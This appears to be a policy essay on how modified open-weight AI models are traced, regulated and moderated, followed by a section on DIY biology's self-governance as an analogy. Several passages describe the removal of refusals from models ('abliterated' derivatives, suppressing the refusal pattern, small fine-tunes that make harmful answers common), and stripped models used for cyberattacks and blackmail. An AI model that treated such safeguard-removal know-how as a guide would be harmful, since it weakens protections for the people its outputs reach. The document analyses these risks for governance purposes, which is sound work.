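One use of tracing is to warn people about inherited flaws. A derivative can inherit flaws from its parent model, so a developer that finds a serious flaw in a model could ask the hub to post a notice on the page of every descendant. If the hub relied only on declared lineage, the notice would miss descendants whose uploaders didn't name a parent model.

A hub could fill many of those gaps with modest computing power. modelDNA takes about two minutes per model, so one machine could check the 1.5 per cent of repositories that receive almost all downloads in about two months. Checking all 2.9 million models would take it 11 years. Four machines could keep up with new uploads at the rate Hugging Face saw in the first seven months of 2026, when it gained roughly 2,500 models a day. A notice on a model's web page still wouldn't reach people who had already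 downloaded the model and never returned to the page.

Knowing a derivative's parent could also help a hub flag lost safeguards, because a refusal test is much more informative if the tester can run it on the parent too. For example, comparing weights could help establish whether the medical model UltraMedical derives from the Llama assistant, which already refused some requests, or from Meta's base model. This would work only if the method can distinguish two such closely related models.

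The fingerprint can't replace the test of refusals, because a cosine of 0.9998 could result from either a harmless improvement in French grammar or the removal of every refusal. Chen and colleagues developed a finer measure that responds to the amount of fine-tuning. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they increased the training data for a Llama model tenfold, while older scores stayed close to 1. A hub could use it to find the derivatives that have changed most, but these aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since a small edit can remove refusals.

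The police should first look up the hash of the fraudster's file. If the fraudster downloaded a stripped model and did not change it, the hash will match a published copy, and the police will know which account posted it. If no copy matches, a fingerprint can probably identify the base model. To identify the modifier's version as well, the police would need a reference collection that includes stripped models. They would still need saved conversations or other evidence to learn what the fraudster asked the model to do.

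Lineage can also support claims about who is responsible for harm, though Thakur and Khoury stress that a similarity score is not a legal finding and that people should weigh it alongside release records and human review. Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the model behind it descends from a volunteer's fine-tune of Gemma. An investigator who knows this can put the same question to Gemma, the volunteer's version and the clinic's version to see where the error first appears. If the volunteer's version already makes the error, the clinic didn't introduce it, though the clinic may still have been careless to use the model without testing it.

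## Who answers for a modified model: modifiers, hosts and the law

Tracing can show that a dangerous dose first appeared in a volunteer's fine-tune and not in Google's original, but it can't settle who should have prevented the harm or who should pay for it. Several people usually contributed to the harm, but lawmakers tend to write rules with a single responsible party in mind.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers had reused flawed code from an earlier machine, where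 physical safety locks had kept the flaw from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those locks out of the Therac-25, and hospital staff had got used to dismissing its frequent and cryptic error messages.

A modified model can involve just as many parties. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to help with blackmail. A hobbyist removes the refusals, a redistributor's script compresses the result, a hub stores the copy, and a nineteen-year-old uses it to blackmail a teacher. The nineteen-year-old is plainly guilty. None of the other four acts would have caused the harm alone, and the parties behind them can each say something in their defence. The company released the model with safeguards, the hobbyist threatened nobody, the redistributor never looked at the file, and the hub stores three million other models.

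Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. This test works badly when other people could have taken the defendant's place. If a dozen hobbyists had each removed the safeguards from a model that was later used for blackmail, the blackmail would have happened without any one of them. Each could therefore escape liability, although together they made such a model easy to find. California's Supreme Court faced a related problem in 1980, when women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them claim damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to market share. That solution would be hard to apply to hobbyists, most of whom sell nothing.

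Williams and colleagues set out three options for governments dealing with such chains. Governments can regulate modifiers directly, require upstream developers to limit the risk from modification, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which injured people can claim compensation. They can also combine these options.

### Rules for modifiers

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against a risky derivative without waiting for the upstream developer. Careful modifiers would know what the law requires of them. Even with a light duty to register, regulators would learn who is modifying which models, which could help them decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile.

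The main drawback is the number of people the rules would cover. Small firms and individuals would struggle most with the costs. Some would give up, and others would ignore the rules, so the authority would need a much larger staff to catch them. If thousands of modifiers had to produce formal safety arguments, there might not be enough experts to write or check them properly. A sensible rule would therefore exempt most modifiers.

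The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

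operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama 3.1, therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of 800 novels, takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. The table shows other modifications of the same model, with illustrative token counts.

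| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long further training | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |
| Fine-tuning on a large specialist dataset | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times below |
| Five passes over 100 short examples | 100,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 50 million times below |
| Finding the refusal pattern in order to suppress it | 20,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 750 million times below |

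The last row counts two operations per parameter rather than six because the program only has to read prompts. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training at about the scale of the third row was enough to make most of Llama's answers to harmful requests unsafe. When nobody knows how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines instead set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10²³ operations. The 100-million-token fine-tune is still about 7,000 times below that.

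The threshold is easy to check, and it exempts people who make modest changes, such as adapting a model to Swahili. But it is almost useless for identifying modifications that remove safeguards, and not a very good guide to new abilities, since fine-tuning with little compute can add a great deal. Williams and colleagues report that, before the Commission set the threshold at one third, the EU's AI Office had indicated that it expected the Act to cover very few modifiers.

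Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have few safety duties. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Act mainly requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and a modifier has to cover only the modification. The duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times what the 8-billion-parameter model took. So for a model of this size, the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require the upstream developer or the modifier to test refusals.

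Another part of the Act depends on what a system is for. Someone who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, a category that includes some medical devices, takes on the duties of its provider, however little computing power the change took. This rule might cover the clinic with the fine-tuned chatbot. It seems better suited to accidental losses of safety, which matter most where vulnerable people rely on a system's answers. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

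Williams and colleagues would regulate a modifier only if the law already regulates the original model and one of two further conditions is met. Either the modifier has significantly altered the safeguards, knowingly or on purpose, or there is another reason to believe the change created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer or heavy use of computing power. The modifier would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. Modifiers could be exempt if the upstream developer had shown that the model was safe even without its safeguards, which would reward worst-case testing of the kind OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

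Under this scheme, someone who stripped GLM-5.3 would have to register if the law covered that model. The novelist who strips a small model probably wouldn't, because a law aimed at the most powerful models wouldn't cover the original. The clinic, which weakened its model's refusals without knowing it, probably wouldn't have to either. The scheme reasonably concentrates on the models that could do the most damage, but it misses most accidental losses. It also relies on anonymous hobbyists in many countries to come forward.

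The UK has a much blunter rule for one kind of model. Legislation that the government introduced in February 2025 contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence applies regardless of computing power, so it can cover someone who trains an adapter at home in 15 minutes and anyone who passes it on. Lawmakers could draw the offence this broadly because such a model has practically no legitimate use. A similar offence for chatbots with their safeguards removed would make criminals of novelists and security testers who use them.

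### Rules for upstream developers

Upstream developers are few, mostly well funded, and know their own models better than anyone else. Making them responsible for the risk from modification would keep the number of regulated companies small. It would also require every developer to take precautions that only some take now. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a comparable one.

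Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty that a law could impose on upstream developers, but the most forceful ones are impractical for open-weight models. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can vet its customers, check whether they are training on weapons data, limit how much they train and cut them off. A developer has none of these controls over people who have the weights, but it can still test in advance how dangerous a modifier could make the model, allow a safety margin for likely improvements, state in the licence which changes are unsafe, and publish the information that modifiers need.

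A strict version of this approach could also discourage openness. If a company is answerable for whatever strangers do with its model, the safest course is to keep the weights private or forbid modification. If the rule is loosely written, however, a company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

In 2024, California nearly enacted a strict law, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives caused catastrophic harm. A modifier would have taken over that duty only after fine-tuning a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Many people in the open-weight community objected that no developer could answer for what others did with published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his objection was that it singled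 out models by size and cost without considering how risky their use was.

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires less. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest companies must also publish and follow a safety framework. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model falls far below that threshold. No US federal statute imposes similar duties on modifiers.

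### Compensation and guidance

Tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. It can deal with dangers no regulator foresaw, and it costs a modifier nothing unless somebody is hurt. Governments could add voluntary guidance without passing a law, and courts might later use it to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Williams and colleagues propose guidance that would tell modifiers to choose properly documented base models, keep the documentation up to date, report incidents, and assess a derivative if they suspect they have made it riskier. This would not have helped the clinic, because it had no such suspicion. It would be better to recommend a short refusal test before and after every fine-tuning, whether or not the modifier suspects a problem.

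Compensation is harder to win in practice than in principle. The injured person has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, usually without seeing the training data or test results. Courts also develop new doctrine slowly. A volunteer who uploaded a model under a nickname may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

Williams and colleagues mention a legal presumption of responsibility as one reform, which would spare the injured person some of this work. A new EU directive on defective products contains a similar presumption, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, so a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its connection to the injury. Anyone who substantially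 modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who gives away a medical fine-tune would therefore probably not be liable, while a company that built the same model into a paid product could be liable for the model's errors. This is a fairly good answer to the problem of many hands, because the company can buy insurance and has a reason to test a free model before selling anything based on it.

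The directive deals poorly with the deliberate removal of safeguards. A model stripped of its safeguards works as its maker promised, so it is difficult to call it defective when someone uses it for blackmail. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the money a pensioner loses to a scam letter.

### Models as content and as tools

Hubs deal with almost everyone in the chain. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. They found that hubs largely regulated themselves because they fell between the laws on AI and those on online platforms.

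Hugging Face had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded the model in June 2022. Kilcher had fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, and had used the new model to post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. The staff eventually blocked access completely, though one user complained that "a model is a tool".

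Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is a tool but can also contain content. Researchers have shown, for example, that GPT-J memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. If a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal picture, storing the model is much like storing a compressed copy of the picture, and a host that ignores a complaint about the model may be liable. But this argument covers few of the models whose refusals have been removed, because removing refusals adds no illegal material. Any objection to these models has to concern what people will do with them.

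Platform laws have the same limit. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host has to act when it learns of illegal content, but a chatbot without refusals is generally legal. The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so it probably falls below that threshold. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave websites until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. An adapter that can generate such images isn't itself an image, so a victim apparently has to wait until somebody publishes one.

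### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it built its content policy around consent, both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the text archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove files and suspend accounts. Uploaders who disagree can complain to it or go to an outside dispute body.

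Stokel-Walker reported that the policy also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, the same maker still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, without "offensive cyber" in its name. Other makers' models advertised for cyberattacks also remained, including a DeepSeek derivative labelled "Cybersecurity Unleashed". Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

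Perhaps someone had complained only about that model. But if the name was the reason, a maker can avoid the rule by choosing a blander one. It is also hard to tell from the name what a model can do. In tests by Anthropic that Stokel-Walker cites, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and without its safeguards it complied with every harmful request in a separate set. Other copies with their safeguards removed would presumably do much the same, unless the editing had damaged them.

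The hub could test the models itself, starting with those that pass a certain number of downloads. This would be fairer than judging models by their names, and it would catch modified models whose names don't reveal the change. But it still would not distinguish a model used by a security tester from one used by a thief.

Hugging Face has far more control over Spaces, the applications that run on its own servers. It can filter requests to an application or switch it off, and downloaded copies elsewhere don't undo that. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the image-editing tools that produced fake nudes for AI Forensics were Spaces. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation. Hugging Face has a weak excuse for allowing this use, since it can stop it without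 removing any models from the hub.

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. An EU ban on "nudifier" tools was approaching in October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026). Such a ban is easiest to apply to an application that advertises undressing, harder to apply to a general image editor that undresses people on request, and hardest to apply to an adapter that reproduces an actress's face.

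Nvidia may soon own the hub and make these decisions. It had not completed the purchase by 4 December 2026 and was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia could easily pay for more moderators, and a company of its size has more to lose from lawsuits and angry governments. But it also sells the chips on which many people run these models, so it has some commercial interest in keeping the catalogue large.

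### Taking down copies

A few accounts and sites supply most copies of models with their safeguards removed, so a few decisions could affect many users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the resulting models to everyone without restriction was different. A takedown makes a model harder to find for people who would not have removed the safeguards themselves.

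Removing one repository leaves copies under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites, such as Ollama's library, so 10a Labs describe it as taking out a single node in a network of mirrors. New models also appear quickly. The second-largest redistributor in the study had posted 936 compressed copies before its account disappeared from Hugging Face. At the peak in early 2026, people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 stripped models a month, so the site would have regained about that number in a month, though not the same models.

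A hub can find identical copies of a model by comparing hashes, and compressed ones by comparing weights. It could therefore remove most of the copies on its own site at once, but it can't remove copies from other sites. The image-model hub Civitai decided to ban models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media reported that users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord as soon as Civitai hinted at changes. Civitai then gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, which was fair to them but also gave the archivists time to work. Thousands of the models reappeared on Hugging Face.

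Hubs could make this harder by sharing fingerprints of the models they remove, much as social networks share hashes of known child abuse images, but they would first have to agree on what to remove. Of the eleven marketplaces that Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023, nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than a model's outputs and uses. Another of the eleven, Shoggoth, was a peer-to-peer system with no policy and no known home country, so a regulator would have no company to send an order to.

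Even so, a model that moves to an obscure site loses much of its audience. Its download link no longer appears in the usual search results, and programs that automatically downloaded it stop working. Since developers seem to choose stripped models largely because they are easy to install, the move probably deters many casual users but has hardly any effect on determined ones.

The case for removal is strongest for adapters made to produce sexual images of a particular person, since most of their users seem to be casual. It is weaker for chatbots stripped of their refusals, which security testers and researchers also use. Removing a medical model that lost its refusals by accident would often be excessive, because the maker may be glad to fix it and a warning on the page would protect people in the meantime.

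### Gated downloads

A hub can also keep a model available but require people to request access. On Hugging Face, an uploader can "gate" a model, which requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading the files. The uploader can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Audnai, the maker of the removed GLM-5.3 derivative, gated the one that remained.

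Gated downloads are a weak barrier to misuse. The uploader sets the conditions, so the person who removed a model's safeguards decides who may download it. Criminals can get past a gate that only requires ticking a box, and one approved user can repost the files somewhere without a gate. The hub could require and verify proof of identity for certain models, which would deter some criminals but also people with good reasons for privacy.

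Gating is more useful against accidents, because it gives the maker contact details for everyone who downloaded the model from its page. A volunteer who discovered a dosing error in a medical fine-tune could write to every clinic that had downloaded the model there, instead of relying on a notice on the page.

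## How amateur biologists governed themselves

Laws and hosting rules reach only some of the people who modify AI models, so much depends on whether a scattered group of hobbyists can restrain itself. Amateur biologists have been working on the same problem since 2008.

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biology means doing experiments outside universities, companies and government laboratories. People do it in kitchens, garages and shared workshops. They extract DNA from strawberries, put a jellyfish gene into yeast to brew glowing beer, or build a $600 version of a DNA-copying machine that normally costs more than $2,000.

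The movement's main organisation, DIYbio.org, grew out of a meeting of about 25 people in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 24 May 2008. According to *About DIYbio.org*, co-founder Mac Cowell opened by asking whether the group could be "the Homebrew Computer Club of biology", after the hobby club of the early personal computer era. Cowell and his co-founder, Jason Bobe, ran an online message board, and small groups met in bars to try simple experiments. After the recession of 2008, shrinking biotech companies sold used equipment cheaply on eBay, and amateurs pooled their money to buy it and rent premises. Genspace, the first community laboratory in the United States, opened in Brooklyn in December 2010, and BioCurious followed in Silicon Valley.

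### Why officials were worried

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer, a geneticist at Stony Brook University, recreated poliovirus from DNA ordered online. The experiment suggested that somebody might one day make a dangerous virus without having a sample of it. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) collects some of the predictions that followed. A congressional commission expected a bioterrorist attack on the United States by 2013, and *The Atlantic* published a scenario in which anonymous hobbyists designed a virus to kill the president.

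The FBI raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 because it suspected they held dangerous chemicals (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023, *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*). In April 2009 iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, stopped admitting amateur teams, citing safety liability. It had no rules for teams without an institution behind them.

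DIYbio.org responded by organising a safety working group. Its founders already wanted to help create standards of good practice before the hobby became widespread, according to the organisation's *Safety* page, which cites ham radio and amateur rocketry as hobbies with their own codes. In 2010 Bobe testified before a presidential bioethics commission, which recommended "prudent vigilance" and no new regulation.

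### Two codes of ethics

Bobe and Todd Kuiken, of the Wilson Center research institute in Washington, brought together representatives of regional groups to write a code. Delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May 2011. Six North American groups, including Genspace and BioCurious, met in San Francisco that July. Kuiken later argued in Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* that rules would work only if the groups developed and agreed on them together.

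The meetings produced two short codes that share five principles: open access, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North Americans added respect for the environment and a defence of tinkering as a way to gain insight. The Europeans added modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), listening to people's concerns, respect for living things, responsibility, and accountability for upholding the code. They also wrote that biotechnology "must" be used only for peaceful purposes, where the North Americans wrote "should".

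The safety principle in both codes reads, in full, "Adopt safe practices." Neither code defines a safe practice, names anyone to judge a breach or sets a penalty. DIYbio.org calls the codes aspirational and invites groups to adapt them. Its *Code of Ethics* page confirms that neither has been formally revised since 2011.

### Expert advice

From January 2013, hobbyists could ask safety questions through a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert. According to DIYbio.org's *How It Works*, anyone could submit a question online without giving a name, and the organisation passed it to a committee of volunteers. Some of them drafted answers to selected questions, and DIYbio.org published the approved answers. According to *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, the volunteers included university biosafety officers, and the Wilson Center and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the service.

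Anonymity presumably encouraged people to ask awkward questions, but it also made them harder to answer. When DIYbio.org closed the service, it wrote in a notice also called *Ask a Biosafety Expert* that the volunteers often knew little about the questioner's workspace, although "context matters a lot". The service had lasted several years, and Mehlman and colleagues report that the cost of liability insurance ended it.

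In December 2011, Genspace recruited an outside board of academic, government and industry professionals, according to Kuiken's *DIYbio*. The board answered safety questions, reviewed whether certain projects were appropriate, checked that the laboratory followed the federal guidelines on recombinant DNA, and helped it use fewer hazardous chemicals. This arrangement avoided the problem of the unseen workspace because its members knew which laboratory they were advising and could follow its projects over time.

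### Rules at the laboratory door

Shared laboratories turned the codes' vague principle into rules people could apply. Most of these laboratories allow only Biosafety Level 1 work, which involves organisms that do not normally cause disease and that people can handle on an open bench. At least one, in Berkeley, California, permits Level 2 work, which involves moderate hazards and requires more precautions.

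At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and their proposed project, and they consult the advisers if the science is outside their expertise. Directors of most community laboratories also approve the chemicals and organisms that people bring in or take out. According to Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, BioCurious requires a safety orientation for everyone who works at its benches, whatever their degrees. Its safety committee can approve, change or reject plans to use an organism that is not on an approved list. The laboratory's code of conduct bans injecting people or taking samples from them, and genetically modified material has to stay in the laboratory where it was made.

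A member who breaks these rules can lose access to the equipment, a penalty that the 2011 codes lack. In 2020 a group of community biosafety leaders published a 260-page handbook with advice on expelling members and recording incidents. It recommends that every laboratory appoint at least one person to screen projects, with a committee to help. When desperate patients ask amateurs for a cheap treatment, it advises laboratories to ignore them, decline with compassion or refer them to professionals. The handbook has no specific safety advice on CRISPR, the gene-editing method that has most expanded what amateurs can attempt, because American regulators had published none.

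### The FBI and iGEM

The FBI gradually moved from raids towards cooperation. In 2006 it had set up a weapons of mass destruction directorate, which ran an outreach programme for synthetic biology, and from 2009 it sent observers to amateurs' meetings and laboratories. In 2011 and 2012 agents and leading amateurs spent several days at conferences explaining their work to each other. Afterwards, laboratory directors had an agent they could call about suspicious behaviour, and agents knew enough to recognise a false alarm. The bureau also introduced laboratories to their local police and fire departments.

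Bobe joked in 2010 that 30 per cent of the people on DIYbio's email list were spammers and the rest were law-enforcement officials. The police were in fact watching while amateur biologists governed themselves, so nobody knows how the biologists would have behaved unobserved.

iGEM has more control over its participants, since a team that wants to compete has to follow its rules. In 2016 one team tried to build a gene drive, a genetic change designed to pass to far more offspring than usual, so that it could spread through a wild population. The attempt failed. Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018) report that safety policies were then extended to cover gene drives, along with a strict ban on release. By 2018 iGEM also had a white list of organisms and parts and required teams to file safety forms. The gene drive rule came after a team had already tried to make one, so iGEM was reacting to events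 in this case, much as governments often do.

### What surveys and incidents reveal

The best-known evidence on what amateur biologists do is the Wilson Center survey that Grushkin and colleagues published in 2013. Its 359 respondents made up perhaps a tenth of the community. Only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home. Of the 210 who answered a question about hazardous organisms, 12 had worked with Biosafety Level 2 material in the previous two years, mostly human cell lines. One person claimed to work with pit vipers. Only 13 per cent had synthesised a gene, and 45 per cent had added a gene to bacteria.

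The survey also found that many amateurs were open to some oversight. Three-quarters opposed more government oversight at the time, but 43 per cent thought it should come in future. Seventy-three per cent favoured openness about their work, while 6 per cent preferred privacy.

These figures describe ordinary members fairly well, but they are little help in judging whether a few members were dangerous. People chose whether to answer, and the researchers found them through message boards, laboratories and community leaders, so anyone working in secret would probably not have taken part. Even a random sample of this size could easily have missed rare cases. If one amateur in 1,000 were doing something dangerous, there would be about an 81 per cent chance (0.999²¹⁰) that 210 randomly chosen people included none of them. The researchers also had close ties to the community they were studying.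 Grushkin co-founded Genspace, Kuiken had helped organise the codes, and Bobe advised on the questions.

Later research has similar gaps. *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025) reports a 2021 survey completed by 152 people. Of these, 76 per cent had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences, and 56 per cent worked or had worked in academia. Many "amateurs" therefore had some experience of institutional science before they entered a community laboratory, and probably brought its safety habits with them.

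Eireiner (2025) also interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany for *Make your own laboratory*. Canadian members said they guided and watched over one another, and that it was hard to make progress without joining the community. They praised the Public Health Agency of Canada, which held national meetings for them in 2016 and 2020 and had added no new rules by early 2023. A few worried about visitors who knew nothing about biosafety.

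*Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), by Lalitha Sundaram, objects that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much oversight these laboratories already have. Sundaram asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether regulation necessarily makes practice safer. Both questions are fair because a university with detailed safety rules can still have careless staff, and a small laboratory where people can see each other's work may spot a mistake sooner.

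Amateur biologists have a good safety record, as far as anyone knows. Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories. But the record omits spills that nobody reported, and home experimenters have no safety office to report them to.

### People who ignored the norms

The best-known dissenter is Josiah Zayner, who sells gene-editing kits through a company called The Odin. In late 2015 Zayner began raising money online for the kits and collected more than $62,000, six times the target. The campaign video showed laboratory dishes stored beside food in a refrigerator. Kuiken wrote that the project did not seem to comply with DIYbio.org's code, but DIYbio.org had no way to stop Zayner from selling the kits.

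In 2017 Zayner livestreamed an injection of CRISPR-edited DNA meant to switch off a gene that limits muscle growth, but it didn't work. The following year another self-experimenter livestreamed injecting a homemade treatment for genital herpes. Mehlman and colleagues thought such experiments had caused no serious harm, though Zayner's injection may have been harmless only because it failed.

Other DIY biologists responded mainly by distancing themselves from Zayner. Several of the Canadians Eireiner interviewed insisted that their work had nothing to do with his, and one said regulators trusted them because "they recognise we're not Josiah Zayner". Keeping this distance gave respectable laboratories a reason to behave well but did not restrain Zayner.

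The movement also contained a rival set of norms. At a 2010 conference, the programmer Meredith Patterson read out a *Biopunk Manifesto* that claimed a right to direct one's own research. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* recounts that the manifesto accepted that researchers were responsible for their work. But it called the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertain dangers justify restrictions, "paternalistic" and rejected it. Someone could sincerely follow the manifesto and still do things that a community laboratory would forbid.

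### Why nothing went badly wrong

Amateur biologists probably avoided disaster mostly because their skills were limited. Much biological technique is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and can't easily get from a written protocol. Jefferson and colleagues found that amateurs struggled even with rudimentary experiments, and that the members doing more sophisticated work tended to be trained biologists. In 2016 Kuiken found that few DIY biologists were using CRISPR, although they could easily get the materials. One of the Canadian interviewees conceded that, apart from some teaching and cheap devices, there was "not too much to show for it".

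A community laboratory's equipment depends partly on its norms. A laboratory that decides to stay at Biosafety Level 1 never buys the safety cabinets it would need to handle a dangerous pathogen. Grushkin and colleagues point out that anyone who smuggled in such a pathogen would be in more danger than the public. The decision not to acquire this capability may have been the movement's most effective rule.

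The effect of the codes is much harder to detect. Genspace was the only community laboratory in the movement when the delegates wrote them, and amateurs had caused no known disaster before then either, so there is no worse earlier record to compare with the later one. Kuiken himself accepted that norms would do little to stop people intent on harm. Norms more plausibly explain the lack of small accidents in shared laboratories, where directors apply specific rules to people they know.

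Companies that make DNA to order provide another barrier. Many now check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and some have agreed to ship only to valid business addresses. Amateurs told researchers that suppliers don't verify those addresses, so the address rule mostly stops people who truthfully give a home address. Sequence screening doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the order rather than the buyer. But few amateurs were making genes at all, so there may rarely have been a dangerous order to detect.

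The law varies too much between countries to explain the record by itself. Germany forbids genetic engineering outside licensed laboratories, while the United States leaves much amateur work alone. The Food and Drug Administration said in 2017 that it was illegal to sell do-it-yourself gene therapy kits without its approval, but by 2023 it had taken no action against an individual amateur. A 2019 California law requires gene therapy kits to carry a warning against using them on oneself, but *MIT Technology Review* could find no product that fitted the definition. If law were the main cause, the United States should have had a noticeably worse record than Germany. *Envisioning grassroots science* attributes even the German groups' preference for the lowest biosafety level to both regulation and their own commitment to safety.

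Luck could account for some of the amateurs' clean safety record between 2008 and 2023. Even if they caused a serious accident once every 15 years on average, the chance of none in that period would be e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. A clean record of that length makes frequent disasters very unlikely, but it is weak evidence about rare ones, and a single escaped pathogen could outweigh everything else in the record.

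### Doubts about self-government

Mehlman and colleagues note that the safety principle in both codes is "merely" an instruction to adopt safe practices. They quote Thomas Landrain and colleagues, who wanted the movement to find an "active and, above all, *binding*" way of handling safety. Expulsion is the heaviest penalty a community laboratory can impose, and it does not deter somebody who works alone. Ham radio, amateur rocketry and recreational drones all have active communities with their own codes, but none relies entirely on self-regulation. In American ham radio, the government oversees the licences while volunteers set and run the exams.

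Some ethicists have a more basic worry, that a movement committed to open-source biology may resist any attempt to govern it. Much of the movement's informal oversight depends on openness, which lets members see and criticise each other's work. But openness also means that people publish protocols without being able to control who uses them or take them back. The legal scholar Ikemoto questions whether the movement is as independent as its ideals suggest, and argues that DIY biology serves institutional science and is vulnerable to capture by the biotechnology industry. If the industry does capture it, investors may come to have more influence over the movement than a code of ethics does.

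*Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists the codes, the expert service and a biosafety training camp, and observes that outsiders remained concerned despite these safety measures. Their concern rose again during the pandemic, when some people tried homemade vaccines on themselves.

Mehlman and colleagues would still keep self-government, mainly because heavy regulation might drive experimenters into secrecy. They propose a volunteer board to review projects in confidence. People who used it could get liability insurance, and a favourable review would help them in court if something went wrong. They also want an ethical duty to report dangerous experiments, which the handbook does not include. The insurance is the strongest part of the proposal because it gives people who work alone a self-interested reason to ask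 for advice. But somebody would have to pay for it, and the earlier expert service closed for lack of money.

### What had changed by 2026

The movement has grown unevenly. In 2013 there were at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America. DIYbio.org's directory now lists 64 worldwide, according to *DIY biology*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, but some of those may have closed. Montreal's laboratory closed its premises in 2022, Toronto's group has apparently gone dormant, and several British laboratories have shut. The places that applied the rules most effectively are therefore also the most likely to run out of money. After 2018, DIYbio.org did little beyond running the directory, which it overhauled in 2026.

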